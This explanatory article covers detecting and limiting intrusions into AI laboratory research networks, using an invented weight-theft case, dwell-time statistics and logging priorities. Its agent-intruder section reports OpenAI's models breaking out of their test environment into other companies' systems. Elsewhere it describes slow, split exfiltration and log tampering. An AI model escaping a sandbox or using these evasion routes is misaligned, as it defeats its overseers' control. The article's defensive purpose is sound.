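# Detecting Intrusions into AI Research Networks Early, and What Late Discovery Costs

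## What an AI research network is and how intrusions unfold

An AI research network is the set of internal computers, storage and shared services that a laboratory uses to train, test and study its models. It includes clusters, which are large groups of computers that work together on the same job. The finished models that customers use usually run on other systems. The research network holds unfinished models, the experiments behind them and a great deal of computing power, and intruders may want any of these.

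Intruders mainly want the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains that weights condense the computing, data and research that went into a model, and that a thief who has them needs little more than some processors and the model's architecture (its structure before training) to use it without restriction. During training, the cluster saves the weights at intervals so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. A laboratory therefore keeps many copies, called checkpoints, of its most valuable file.

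Algorithmic insights, the unpublished methods and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper to train, are harder to guard than model weights. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, pointed out that such a secret can be a couple of lines of code. An engineer can carry an architecture out of the building in memory, as RAND notes, and far more staff need to know it than need to copy the weights. Weights run to terabytes, and *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS, counts that size as an advantage for the defender. Monitoring for large transfers can protect weights for this reason, but it does almost nothing to protect algorithmic insights.

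### The parts of the network

A training cluster is in effect a supercomputer. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides such a machine into four zones. Users log in and move files through an access zone, the only one connected directly to outside networks. Their jobs run in a computing zone, often on machines with graphics processors (GPUs). A storage zone keeps the data. Administrators use a management zone to configure the machines, schedule jobs and collect records. A later NIST draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), reserves direct logins to the management and storage zones for administrators. Researchers open stored files from the machines they work on. Both documents cover more than AI laboratories, and NIST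 has since drafted an analysis of AI data centres that starts from this work and looks for the differences.

A laboratory adds other services around this core. An evaluation cluster tests models, often by giving them a computer to operate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers that execute whatever actions the model chooses. Package mirrors are internal copies of public software libraries that let machines without internet access install what they need. Code repositories store the laboratory's own programs, and build pipelines turn that code into running software. Experiment logs are researchers' notes on settings and results, and are separate from the security logs described below. Staff also use chat and document systems.

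A laboratory uses cloud accounts to control who can do what in the parts of the network it rents. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described a research network on Microsoft's cloud that relied on Microsoft's login service. Contractors such as data labellers and outside testers may have accounts that give them access to several of these systems.

| Part | What an intruder could take | What an intruder could alter |
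|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Weights in memory, computing time | Running jobs, training data and so the model itself |
| Evaluation cluster | Unreleased models' answers, test questions | Test results on which safety decisions rest |
| Checkpoint storage | Complete copies of the weights | Saved weights, by damage, deletion or replacement |
| Code repositories and build pipelines | Algorithmic insights, passwords left in code | Software that the whole cluster then runs |
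| Package mirrors | Credentials, a list of the software in use | Packages that other machines install |
| Experiment logs | Knowledge of what worked and what failed | Results that guide the next training run |
| Chat and documents | Plans, designs, passwords sent in messages | Instructions that seem to come from a colleague |
| Cloud accounts | Entry to most of the above | Permissions, network rules, recording of events |
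| Contractors' access | Whatever the contractor may read | Data or code that the contractor supplies |

Sabotage gets less attention than theft, perhaps because theft is easier to picture. Thiergart argues that covert, slow-building sabotage could set a laboratory back substantially and would be very hard to detect.

The table's rows are also less separate than they look. Guo and colleagues warn in the 2024 guidance that, depending on the configuration, full administrator rights on one computing machine may give the same rights on every system in the cluster. A hostile machine that attaches itself to the file system controls all the data there. RAND also lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data among the routes to stolen weights, and Thiergart said in 2025 that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' laptops. A monitoring plan that covers only the official checkpoint storage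 would miss those copies.

### One intrusion, step by step

In an invented case, a contractor who writes test questions for a laboratory opens a document attached to a job offer, and the document installs a program on her laptop. The laptop is now the intruder's foothold, the first machine or account that he controls. The program leaves two traces: an unfamiliar entry in the laptop's records, and short, hourly connections to an outside server that nobody at the laboratory has contacted before. If the laptop belongs to the contractor's own firm, the laboratory may hold neither record.

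The intruder then steals credentials, meaning passwords, keys or other proofs of identity. The contractor's browser stores a token, which is data that lets her return to a site without logging in again. The intruder copies the token and uses it to open the laboratory's code repository under her name. He doesn't need to enter a password, so there are no failed logins. The repository's records do show her account being used from an unfamiliar network address at an hour when she is asleep.

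The intruder next attempts lateral movement, which means spreading from the foothold to other machines and accounts. He searches the code for passwords and finds, in an old script, the key to an account that evaluation jobs use to fetch files. With it he reaches the cluster and tests which machines answer. The same key also opens checkpoint storage, because somebody widened its permissions before a deadline and never narrowed them. These steps leave traces in both the repository and the cluster. In the repository, there is a burst of searches by a contractor who normally opens a handful of files. On the cluster, an account meant for automatic jobs is active on a login machine where no job is running, and there are connection attempts to one machine after another.

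On Thursday he copies a checkpoint to a temporary folder, compresses it and cuts it into pieces. Storage records show that an account that has never trained a model has read every part of one. Exfiltration, the copying of data out of the network without permission, takes another nine days. Each night he sends some pieces to storage he has rented from the laboratory's own cloud provider, so that the destination looks ordinary. No single night's outbound traffic (data leaving the network, which security staff call egress) stands out, but the total over nine nights is suspicious. Some such thefts would not appear in records of the main internet link because, according to IAPS, weights can also leave through management networks and covert channels.

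Before leaving, the intruder creates a spare account for a later visit and deletes the records on the machines he used. The deletion leaves a gap in those records. Any copies the machines had already sent to a central store survive unless he has also reached that store.

Almost every trace of this intrusion could have an innocent explanation. Contractors travel, researchers run odd searches, and backup programs read whole checkpoints. The sequence is hard to explain away for someone who can compare records from the repository, cluster, storage and network, but probably not for someone who sees only one of these sources. Some intrusions also skip the early steps. For example, an employee who already has permission to read the checkpoint needs only the last two.

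### Prevention, detection and response

Prevention stops a step from succeeding. In the invented case, a key with narrower permissions would have kept the intruder out of checkpoint storage. OpenAI's 2024 description includes several such measures: more than one person must approve access to weights, permissions expire, and machines may connect only to approved outside destinations. Detection means noticing that a step has been attempted or has succeeded. Response means cutting the intruder off and repairing the damage. OpenAI deliberately left the details of its detection out of its description. That caution is reasonable, but it makes a laboratory's prevention much easier for an outsider to judge than its detection.

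Detection starts from the log, a stored record of events such as logins, file reads and connections. An alert is an automatic notice that recorded events match a pattern judged suspicious. Many of these patterns depend on a baseline, the normal activity with which staff or software compare new activity. For example, a login at three in the morning means little if the researcher always works at night. A tripwire, also called a canary, is a decoy file, account or credential. It needs no baseline because nobody has a legitimate reason to touch it. If the old script had also contained a false key, the intruder might well have tried it and revealed his presence. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI listed tripwires among the additions to its research environments.

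In threat hunting, staff search logs and machines for intruders that no alert has revealed. They usually start from a guess, for instance that a person is using an account meant for automated tasks.

Two intervals measure how well detection and response work. Dwell time runs from the intruder's entry to discovery, and response time runs from discovery until the intruder can do no more. If staff discover the invented intrusion four weeks after the contractor opened the document, and take two days to close every account and connection, the dwell time is four weeks and the response time is two days. Even an immediate response would not have recovered the checkpoint, which was gone by the end of the second week, but it would still have prevented the intruder's second visit.

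### Why a research network is harder to watch than an office

A security team in an ordinary office can assume that staff run a known set of programs, send fairly small files and log out in the evening, but researchers do not reliably do any of these things.

Researchers routinely move checkpoints and datasets between clusters, so a transfer that would look suspicious in an accounts department is not by itself evidence of an intrusion. Inspecting the traffic can also slow it down. Guo and colleagues explain in the 2024 guidance that supercomputing centres often place their file-transfer machines on a special network path instead of behind an ordinary firewall for this reason. The 2025 draft proposes inspecting a duplicate of the traffic while the original passes untouched. This avoids slowing the researchers' transfers, but it can only detect a theft in progress, not block it. *Data Center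 Security Standards for AI*, a gap analysis by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, is more pessimistic and warns that office monitoring techniques may be infeasible at the data rates of AI work.

Unfamiliar code is also normal on a research network. People write and rebuild their own software, and sandboxes run code that a model produced seconds earlier. An alert for every unfamiliar program, which would be sensible in an office, would fire all day here. Software often arrives in containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs, and some auditing tools cannot see inside them. Machines in a cluster may also read one another's memory directly, for speed. These transfers can bypass the core of the operating system and its protections.

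When jobs or people share a credential, a log entry shows what happened but not, by itself, which of them was responsible. Before the July 2026 incident, many research workloads used one credential for the internal package service by design, according to OpenAI's technical report. Long sessions cause a related problem, because an intruder who takes over an open session produces no new login to examine. Supercomputing centres often set no limit on how long a user can go without reauthenticating, according to the 2025 NIST draft, because an interruption could disrupt work in progress.

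Research also depends on reading other people's work. If a few hundred people have access to most of the code, the baseline of normal activity becomes so broad that a careful thief's activity looks normal against it. The baseline also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that research can require rapid changes to infrastructure and, in some cases, exceptions to the usual controls. If new tools and machines appear every week, a month-old baseline will flag legitimate work, and the new machines may not yet send their logs anywhere.

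Some users of such systems value security only as long as it does not slow them down, according to Guo and colleagues in 2024. The Foundation for American Innovation says that lost computing time also complicates any decision to contain an intrusion. Staff will want more certainty before they stop a training run to investigate an ambiguous alert than before they disconnect one laptop.

Still, intrusions are easier to detect in some zones than in others. Machines in the access zone work much like ordinary servers, and general security tools are available for them, according to the 2024 guidance. Few people need access to the management zone, so a strange login there should stand out. A team with limited time would do well to start with these two zones, where the range of normal activity is narrow, before attempting the computing zone.

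### The kinds of intruder

RAND sorts attackers into five grades by resources and capability. For monitoring, speed and patience matter at least as much.

Criminals want money. They may steal data and demand payment not to release it, lock files, or use the GPUs for their own purposes. They have other possible victims and little reason to spend a year on one laboratory, so they tend to move quickly and accept a greater risk of being noticed. Those who use extortion eventually reveal the intrusion themselves when they demand payment.

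State intruders can wait a long time before acting. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the most capable of them as institutions with state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public. RAND reports that most advanced intrusions of this type last for years before discovery, and the national-security experts it interviewed said that most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Known cases therefore probably understate what such intruders can do. States can also act quickly when they choose to, and one that has waited quietly for a particular model can copy it as fast as any criminal once the model exists.

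Insiders know where things are and begin with a valid account, so there is no foothold or stolen password to detect. They can act in one afternoon or spend a year reading slightly more than their job requires. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about much but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Some insiders mean no harm but make mistakes. Others act for somebody else. RAND's list of attack methods includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job, so someone working for a patient state may well look like an ordinary employee in the logs.

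Autonomous agents are AI models that pursue a task through many steps without a person directing each one. An outside attacker can use them as tools, or the intruder can be a laboratory's own agent. In 2025, Thiergart urged laboratories to treat their own models as a new type of insider, a year before OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and into other companies' systems. Agents work through nights and weekends, many at a time, so an alert left unread until Monday is a poor defense against them. A failed attempt does not discourage them as it might a person. Their activity can also look like legitimate work, since evaluations require them to run unfamiliar code in a sandbox. However, a laboratory can often read the reasoning its own agents write as they work, an advantage it doesn't have with human intruders.

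## Working out how soon an intrusion must be found

In the invented case, the checkpoint was gone after about two weeks, and the response took two days. Staff needed to discover the intruder within about twelve days to save the checkpoint, but they took four weeks.

The security consultant Winn Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, turned this kind of sum into a general rule, and Schwartau presented it at the hacker conference DEF CON the same summer. By his own account in Times Higher Education, he and a companion worked it out on bar napkins in Warsaw while they waited five hours for their hosts. The rule is:

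P > D + R

P (protection) is the time an attacker needs to achieve his goal, D (detection) is the dwell time, and R (reaction) is the response time. An asset is safe only if P is greater than D + R.

Schwartau illustrates the rule with a jewellery shop. A plate-glass window doesn't delay a burglar with a hammer, so P is zero. The alarm goes off within a second, and the burglar expects to have two minutes before the police arrive. The shop is exposed for 121 seconds, and the owner could lose whatever the burglar can carry off in that time.

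Schwartau splits the reaction to an attack on a computer network into steps. In his hypothetical example, a detection system notices the attack in 10 seconds, notifying the security staff takes 2 minutes, somebody takes 5 minutes to get to a keyboard, and the repair takes another 2. The total is 9 minutes and 10 seconds, and detection is a tiny part of it. Schwartau admits that the 5 minutes are generous, and mentions cases in which notification alone took up to 64 hours, the length of a weekend from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday.

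*When to Invest in Security* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) gives a real example of slow reaction. In February 2014, the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight hijacked his own plane and told ground control, so nobody had to detect anything. The plane still landed in Geneva, at 6:02 on a Monday morning, without an escort of Swiss fighters because the Swiss Air Force did not fly before eight.

Schwartau sets P to zero for networks in general because nobody can measure how long their protections will hold. He is right about most of P, since no one can calculate how long an intruder will take to find a useful password. Model weights are a partial exception because the time needed to upload them can be calculated from their size and the speed of the connection. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* bases its case for capping uploads on the large size of the weights.

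### How long a copy takes

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, occupies 2 terabytes (TB), or 16 trillion bits. Dividing the number of bits by the thief's sending rate gives the copying time. The last two columns of the table show the copying time minus a response time. This is the longest defenders can take to discover the theft, counted from the start of copying, and still stop it before it finishes.

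| Thief's sustained rate | Time to copy 2 TB | Latest discovery if response takes two days | Latest discovery if response takes one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | Always too late | Always too late |
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | Always too late | 3.4 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours | Always too late | 43 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 16.5 days | 18.5 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 183 days | 185 days |

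At 10 Gbit/s, only an automatic block could stop the theft. At 100 Mbit/s, a team that needs two days to respond loses the weights even if it notices the theft immediately, while a team that needs an hour has most of two days to notice. At 1 Mbit/s, this difference in response time hardly matters, and the outcome depends almost entirely on how soon the team discovers the theft. So a laboratory with fast connections gains more from responding faster than from better detection, but detection becomes relatively more important as the laboratory slows those connections.

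The table includes only the time needed to copy the weights. An intruder also needs time to reach them, and any trace he leaves on the way can alert staff before the copying starts. In the invented case, the burst of searches in the code repository came before he accessed a checkpoint. It's still prudent to assume this extra time is zero, because an employee who already has access may not need any.

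The thief can also shorten the copying time by compressing the weights before sending them and by using several routes at once, since their rates add up. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example in which 10,000 compromised servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. The rate in the table is therefore the total across every route out of the network, and a limit on one link does not guarantee that the total stays at or below that rate.

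### How long intruders stay

The usual benchmark for dwell time comes from Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm that investigates intrusions for clients. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report*, which covers its 2025 investigations, gives a median dwell time of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who use false identities to get hired and then work from inside.

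One family of intrusions lasted much longer. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor (a program that lets an intruder return at will) called BRICKSTORM and attributes it to groups with suspected links to China. The victims included technology companies and law firms, and the intruders stayed undetected for 393 days on average. That figure is a mean, which a few very long stays could have raised, so it isn't directly comparable with the median of 122.

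Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of Mandiant's cases. An outside party told them in 34%, and the intruder told them in 14%. The median delay before discovery was about 9 days when the victim's own staff made the discovery and 25 days when an outsider did, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

In some crimes, one group breaks in and passes its access to a second group, such as a ransomware gang. The 22 seconds in that headline is the median time between the break-in and the hand-off in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) explains that the first group's software often installs the second group's program automatically. Help Net Security adds that hand-offs occurred in only 9% of investigations, and that in one of them about 70 minutes passed before the second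 group began to work by hand. A security team therefore usually has more than 22 seconds to act, but if it leaves a minor alert until the afternoon, it should assume that a more dangerous group already has a way in.

All these figures probably make intrusions look shorter than they are. They include only intrusions that somebody has discovered, so they miss those still going on undetected. Extortionists lower the median dwell time further because they reveal themselves when they demand money. In 44% of ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the intruder.

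An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Ten companies suffer intrusions. At four of them, extortionists demand payment after 5 days. At three, staff find a spy after 120 days, and at the other three, nobody ever does. An investigator who sees only the seven discovered cases will report a median time to discovery of 5 days. The median for all ten is 120 days, and a company that worries only about spies should expect at least that.

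Changes from year to year are hard to interpret for the same reason. SecurityWeek notes that Mandiant's median fell from 146 days in 2015 to 10 in 2023. More extortion can lower the median without any improvement in monitoring, and the median can rise if companies with better monitoring begin to find old intrusions they would once have missed. Mandiant thinks the later rise to 14 days likely reflects the number of espionage and North Korean cases, which is a change in the mix of cases.

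For an AI laboratory, 122 days is a better starting point than 14, since spies and fake employees are among the intruders it has most reason to fear. Even 122 days is probably too low for the most capable states, whose operations rarely become public.

### Setting the copying time against the dwell time

A 2 TB copy takes longer than 14 days only if the thief's average rate stays below about 13 Mbit/s. The limit is about 1.5 Mbit/s for 122 days and less than 0.5 Mbit/s for the 393 days of BRICKSTORM. At 1.5 Mbit/s, the thief takes about 16 gigabytes a day, less than a hundredth of one full checkpoint. That would be easy to miss on a network where researchers routinely move whole checkpoints.

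A limit set at the median would also fail about half the time, since half of discovered intrusions last longer. Working out the chances of meeting other limits requires the whole distribution, which Mandiant's summary does not give. Farhang and Grossklags provide an older one. They searched a public database of disclosed breaches up to 2016 and found 150 cases of hacking or malicious software with an exact discovery time. Defenders discovered 23% of these within 20 days, 33% within 60 days and about 72% within 198 days.

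These numbers give rough odds of catching a thief before he finishes copying the 2 TB model. If he can send 10 Mbit/s, the copy takes 18.5 days, and the defenders in the database would have caught fewer than one thief in four by then. At 1 Mbit/s it takes 185 days, and they would have caught around seven in ten. The true odds are surely worse, because the calculation leaves out response time and the database, like Mandiant's figures, leaves out intrusions that nobody found. Still, the calculation suggests that cutting the thief's upload speed by a factor of ten could roughly triple the chance of saving the weights, even if detection doesn't improve.

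The same database has little information on how quickly thieves work, and records an exact time for when data first left the victim's network in only five cases. Four of those cases also have a time for discovery, and in all four the data left before the intrusion was discovered (7 days versus 10, 2 days versus 15, two weeks versus a month, and two months versus a year). Farhang and Grossklags judge the available timing data to be insufficient, which seems right given only five cases.

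### How harm grows for each asset

The rule P > D + R treats harm as all or nothing, depending only on whether the intruder finishes before being stopped. Schwartau warns that the rule needs to be applied separately to secrecy, integrity and availability, because breaches of each happen in different ways and over different periods. On a research network, the harm from a day's delay depends heavily on what the intruder is after.

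The harm from stealing **model weights** comes closest to all or nothing. Half of a checkpoint is of little use to someone who wants to run the model, so the harm stays low until the last piece arrives, then jumps, and the laboratory cannot reverse it. Discovering the intrusion the day before the copy is complete is almost as useful as discovering it on the first day, provided that the thief cannot come back for the rest, and far more useful than discovering it the day after.

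A completed theft may do less harm if it took longer. Rinberg and colleagues note that when a theft is spread over months or years, the model may no longer be valuable by the time the thief has all of it. This applies more to a commercial rival than to someone who wants the model's dangerous abilities, because a model that can help with a serious cyberattack can still do so after a better one is released.

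**Algorithmic insights** have no such grace period. A one-megabyte document leaves the network in 8 seconds even at 1 Mbit/s, so copying time adds almost nothing to P, and the laboratory is like the jewellery shop. The first document may hold the most important idea. After that, harm grows about as fast as the researchers produce new results, since an intruder who stays can read each one as they write it. If the first documents do harm a and each further day adds b, the harm after t days is a + bt. Discovery stops the daily harm but cannot undo a. This is a realistic worry, because in several of the BRICKSTORM cases investigated, the intruders logged in to internal code stores with legitimate credentials and downloaded whole repositories.

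**Credentials** do harm through what they open, which often includes more credentials. Yoder and colleagues describe an intruder who reached a company's password vault and apparently ran a tool that extracted everything in it. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports that attackers stole keys from software suppliers and used them to enter the networks of the suppliers' customers. An intruder's access can therefore grow at an increasing rate. If he starts with one account and doubles the number he controls every week, he has 4 after two weeks and 16 after four. The doubling stops when he runs out of accounts, but by then the laboratory has to replace nearly all of them. Early discovery is most useful when credentials are stolen, and even a single stolen token deserves a fast response, though nothing valuable has been taken yet.

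Tampering makes everything that follows it suspect. If an intruder alters the training data on day 10 of a 90-day run and staff discover it on day 12, they return to the day 9 checkpoint and lose three days of training. If they discover it on day 80, they lose more than two months. If they can't establish when the intruder made the change, they have to return to the last checkpoint they trust, which may be older still. The harm grows steadily during training, then jumps if the laboratory releases the model or bases the next one on it. Unlike theft, tampering can be reversed as long as the laboratory keeps a clean earlier checkpoint where the intruder can't reach it.

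These curves lead to different deadlines on the same network. For weights, staff can calculate the deadline from the time it takes to copy them. The other assets have no natural deadline, so a laboratory has to decide how much loss it could tolerate, such as how many days of training it could repeat, and work back from that to a deadline.

### Whether detection helps once the weights are gone

Detecting a theft after it has finished cannot recover the weights. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post about limits on outbound traffic, accepts that detection makes no difference against an attacker who can take the whole model in one operation, because the weights are gone before anyone can respond. This is correct at 10 Gbit/s, so paying analysts to read alerts the next morning would do nothing to protect the weights.

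The reply in the same post is that a limit on outbound traffic gives defenders more time to detect and respond to a theft. It caps the speed of the theft even if the intruder controls every machine behind it. Rinberg and colleagues divide thefts into fast ones, which finish before a person can intervene, intermediate ones, which take days or weeks, and slow ones, which take months or years. A limit slows a fast theft enough to move it into one of the other groups, where detection can help. They studied servers that answer users' requests, where a thief might hide weights inside the model's replies. For a 1 TB model, they estimate that their method of checking the replies would lengthen such a theft from about one day to more than 200 days.

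Detection also slows thieves it never catches. Rinberg and colleagues note that any detection scheme forces the thief to choose between getting caught and staying below the rate the scheme can detect. If a laboratory reliably notices any unexplained flow above 5 Mbit/s, a careful thief who stays under that rate needs at least 37 days to take 2 TB. During that time he has to keep his foothold, his stolen account and his temporary files in place, and staff may come across any of them.

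The objection is even weaker for everything other than the stolen copy. After a theft, the intruder may still be reading research notes, altering data or waiting for the next checkpoint. A laboratory that doesn't know about the theft will also keep deciding whom to warn and what to release as if it alone held the model. The objection is therefore a good argument for slowing outbound traffic first, but not for giving up on detection.

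### Limiting a stay without finding the intruder

A laboratory can also cut an intruder's stay short without detecting the intrusion, by rebuilding machines from clean copies and letting credentials expire. The best-known answer to how often it should do this comes from *FlipIt*, a game that van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) devised at RSA Laboratories and MIT.

In FlipIt, an attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a password or a server. Either can seize it at any moment by making a move, and every move has a fixed cost. For the attacker, a move is a break-in. For the defender, it might be a rebuild or a new password. Neither sees the other's moves, and a player learns who held the resource only by moving. Each player's score is:

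benefit = share of time in control − (cost of a move × moves per day)

Suppose an attacker gains from a break-in only if it gives him more than ten days of control. If the defender rebuilds the server every nine days, even an attacker who breaks in immediately after each rebuild gets only nine days, so he does better by giving up. An attacker who doesn't know when the rebuilds happen will arrive, on average, halfway between two of them, so any interval shorter than twenty days is enough to deter him. *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, by Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, gives the general result. If an attacker needs more than k days of control to gain from a break-in, a defender who rebuilds at regular intervals drives out an attacker who learns the time of each previous rebuild by rebuilding more often than once every k days. Against an attacker without that information, rebuilding more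 often than once every 2k days is enough.

The defender can keep this up only if her moves take much less effort than the attacker's. When both sides move at regular intervals, they are in equilibrium if neither can do better by changing pace, and the player whose moves take more effort then gets no benefit. Bowers and colleagues therefore recommend making rebuilds easy. Staff can restore a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) from a clean copy in a couple of minutes, while a physical machine needs wiping and reinstalling. They also recommend making break-ins harder, for example by splitting a secret key over several servers so that an intruder has to control all of them.

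Regular intervals become a weakness if the attacker has the resources to keep coming back. If he knows that a password changes every 90 days, he can steal the new one straight after each change and keep the account almost permanently, so Bowers and colleagues advise random intervals. In one version of the game with random timing, the defender's benefit was about 0.13 when the two sides' moves cost the same and 0.75 when the attacker's cost four times as much. They also suggest hiding the times of clean-ups from the attacker, possibly by not logging them at all. But a laboratory may need those times to reconstruct an intrusion, so it would do better to log them where the intruder can't look.

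Monitoring is still useful in the game. Van Dijk and colleagues find that any information about the opponent's moves helps a player, because the defender can use it to time her own moves better and waste fewer of them.

The model suits credentials and stolen computing time, where the intruder gains by staying. It fits weights badly, since less than half an hour of control may be enough to steal them, and a thief who loses access halfway through can return for the rest. Rebuilding slows the thief only if each return takes effort. Expiring credentials might have helped more in the invented case. If the laboratory's keys had expired after a month, the key in the old script would probably have been useless, and a short-lived token would have given the intruder little time in the repository. Mandiant advises extremely short lifespans for access tokens and browser sessions.

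Rebuilding must also reach every foothold. Yoder and colleagues report that the BRICKSTORM intruders typically worked through one compromised device and kept two or more in reserve. In one case, after the victim had begun its investigation, they planted a new backdoor set to stay inactive until a date months away. Many of these backdoors sat on network appliances that security teams rarely monitor, and Kutscher says they routinely survived reboots and standard clean-ups. A laboratory that rebuilt its servers every week but not these appliances would not have removed the intruders.

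On a research network, machines in the middle of a long training run are the hardest to rebuild, because staff would have to interrupt the run. But staff can replace an evaluation sandbox after every job and a login machine overnight, which at least keeps an intruder from staying permanently on the machines where outsiders and unfamiliar code most often come in.

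## Choosing what to record and how long to keep it

Rebuilding a machine removes an intruder but can also destroy the evidence of what they did there. Staff who discover an intrusion months later have only the logs that someone recorded at the time, copied off the machine and kept.

Governments have published rankings of log sources for ordinary organisations. *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with US and other allied agencies in 2024, puts critical systems and the data most likely to attract an attacker first, followed by services exposed to the internet and login servers. A 2025 companion, *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, covers the logs to load first into a SIEM, the software in which analysts search logs and run alerts. It begins with security software on individual machines, and puts containers eighth and Linux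 machines twelfth. That order is a starting point for a typical office network, and the companion advises organisations to adapt it. Research clusters usually run Linux and use containers heavily, so a laboratory needs a different order. The one below favours records that tie an action to an account and that an intruder can't easily avoid creating.

### The sources, in order of value

Identity and login systems are the first to record because nearly every step of an intrusion uses an account. Their logs show who logged in, from which address, and who created accounts or widened permissions. They don't reveal an intruder who copies the token of an open session, as in the invented case, and they can't distinguish between people who share a credential. An intruder with administrator rights may also turn off logging. OMB's *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities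 Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (2021), a White House budget office rule for US federal agencies, therefore included changes to logging settings and alert rules among the cloud events to record.

Cluster control systems come next. The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, records who started each job and where it ran. This can sometimes show who used a shared credential. If the credential fetched a file from a machine at 3:10 and only one job was running there, the scheduler's record shows which researcher submitted that job. It doesn't show what the job did, so nine hours on 64 GPUs can look the same whether the job trained a model or cracked passwords. An administrator can also delete the job history, and programs that an intruder starts directly on a machine never appear in it. Staff can detect such programs by comparing the scheduler's record with the machine's own.

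After an intrusion, the laboratory's managers will want to know whether the intruder took the weights, and records of reads from checkpoint storage are the best evidence. Each record needs the account, the machine, the file and the number of bytes. Staff should check that the storage system records reads. For Google's cloud, the 2021 rule told agencies to enable logging of data reads as well as writes. Storage logs don't cover copies of the weights on laptops or in a GPU's memory. If a cluster machine opens the file system on behalf of all its jobs, the log may show only the machine, not the account. An intruder who takes over the backup program's account has little need to erase the records, since that account reads every checkpoint anyway.

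Logs of outbound connections show which address sent data, how much, where and when. They come from firewalls, from proxies (servers that pass on web requests) and from the DNS service, which translates names into network addresses. An intruder who controls only a research machine can't delete the firewall's record of its traffic. But these logs usually don't show what an encrypted connection carried, and they miss any route without a sensor. An address in the logs may also have since passed to another machine, so the laboratory needs records of which machine held each address and when. *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion* treats logging allowed inbound connections as optional, but recommends logging outbound connections whether the firewall allowed or blocked them. This is sensible because data stolen over the network leaves through connections that were allowed.

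Host logs, which come from individual machines, contain the most detail, including programs started, commands typed and files opened. The Australian Signals Directorate emphasises them because many intruders use tools already on the machine, such as Python and curl (a file-transfer tool). Researchers use both every day, so host logs on a cluster are more useful for reconstructing an intrusion than for noticing one. They can miss activity inside containers and direct reads of another machine's memory. They are also the easiest logs to erase, because an intruder with administrator rights can delete the local file.

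An evaluation cluster can also use the transcripts of the models it tests as a source of evidence. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its Logging Reference Architecture in August 2026. The guide advises agencies to log prompts, model outputs and agents' decisions and actions, according to a security vendor's blog post, *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026). Unlike a host log, a transcript can explain why an agent ran a command, although the agent's account of its reasoning may be wrong or incomplete. Transcripts can also contain algorithmic insights and passwords, so a laboratory has to restrict access to them as carefully as to its code.

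Package mirrors record which machine downloaded which software and who uploaded each new version, but not what the software did once installed. An intruder who controls the mirror can replace a package and alter the record to match. Staff can detect the replacement if they keep a hash of each original package (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) on another system.

Code repositories belong higher in the order for a laboratory that worries more about algorithmic insights than about weights. Their access logs show searches, downloads and the use of tokens from unfamiliar addresses, but not which parts of a repository someone reads after downloading it. The code's change history can't replace an access log because it doesn't record people who only viewed the code, and an intruder with sufficient rights can rewrite the history.

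Network appliances, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways, produce few logs about themselves, mainly of administrators' logins, configuration changes and, on some devices, attempts to read the configuration. An intruder inside an appliance may leave little trace because many appliances can't run ordinary security software. The BRICKSTORM intruders often used such appliances. Some appliances keep their logs in a small memory that is erased on restart or overwrites old events when full, so an intruder could also generate harmless events to overwrite the important ones. Appliance logs come near the end of this order because they contain little about what an intruder did elsewhere, but they are small enough to keep for years.

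Contractors' systems come last only because the laboratory usually can't see them. In the invented case, the contractor's employer might have wiped her laptop for the next employee without knowing it held evidence. OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), which replaced the 2021 rule, also covers systems that outside parties run on an agency's behalf. A laboratory can write a similar duty into its contracts. It can also lend contractors laptops that send logs to the laboratory's own store, so it doesn't have to ask for evidence later.

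### Keeping the logs out of the intruder's reach

Whoever controls a system can usually alter its records, and this is true of most of these sources. The security company Blumira notes in its summary of the allied guidance that intruders are known to do this to avoid or delay detection. A laboratory therefore needs a second copy in a separate store, under administrator accounts that don't work anywhere else on the network. If the cluster's administrators can also delete the central logs, an intruder who steals one of their accounts can remove both copies.

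The store should be write-once, meaning that nobody can change or delete an entry until a set date. This protects only entries that have already arrived. If a machine sends its logs every hour, an intruder has up to an hour to edit them before they are sent, so the 2021 rule required agencies to forward logs in nearly real time. It also required an alert whenever logging stopped unexpectedly. Somebody has to check each of these alerts, even though on a research network some will mean only that a machine has crashed.

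An intruder can also leave the log stream running and feed it false entries, which write-once storage then preserves. The best defence is to record the same event in two places that the intruder is unlikely to control at the same time. A host log that shows little activity overnight is not convincing if the firewall recorded 200 gigabytes leaving that machine during those hours.

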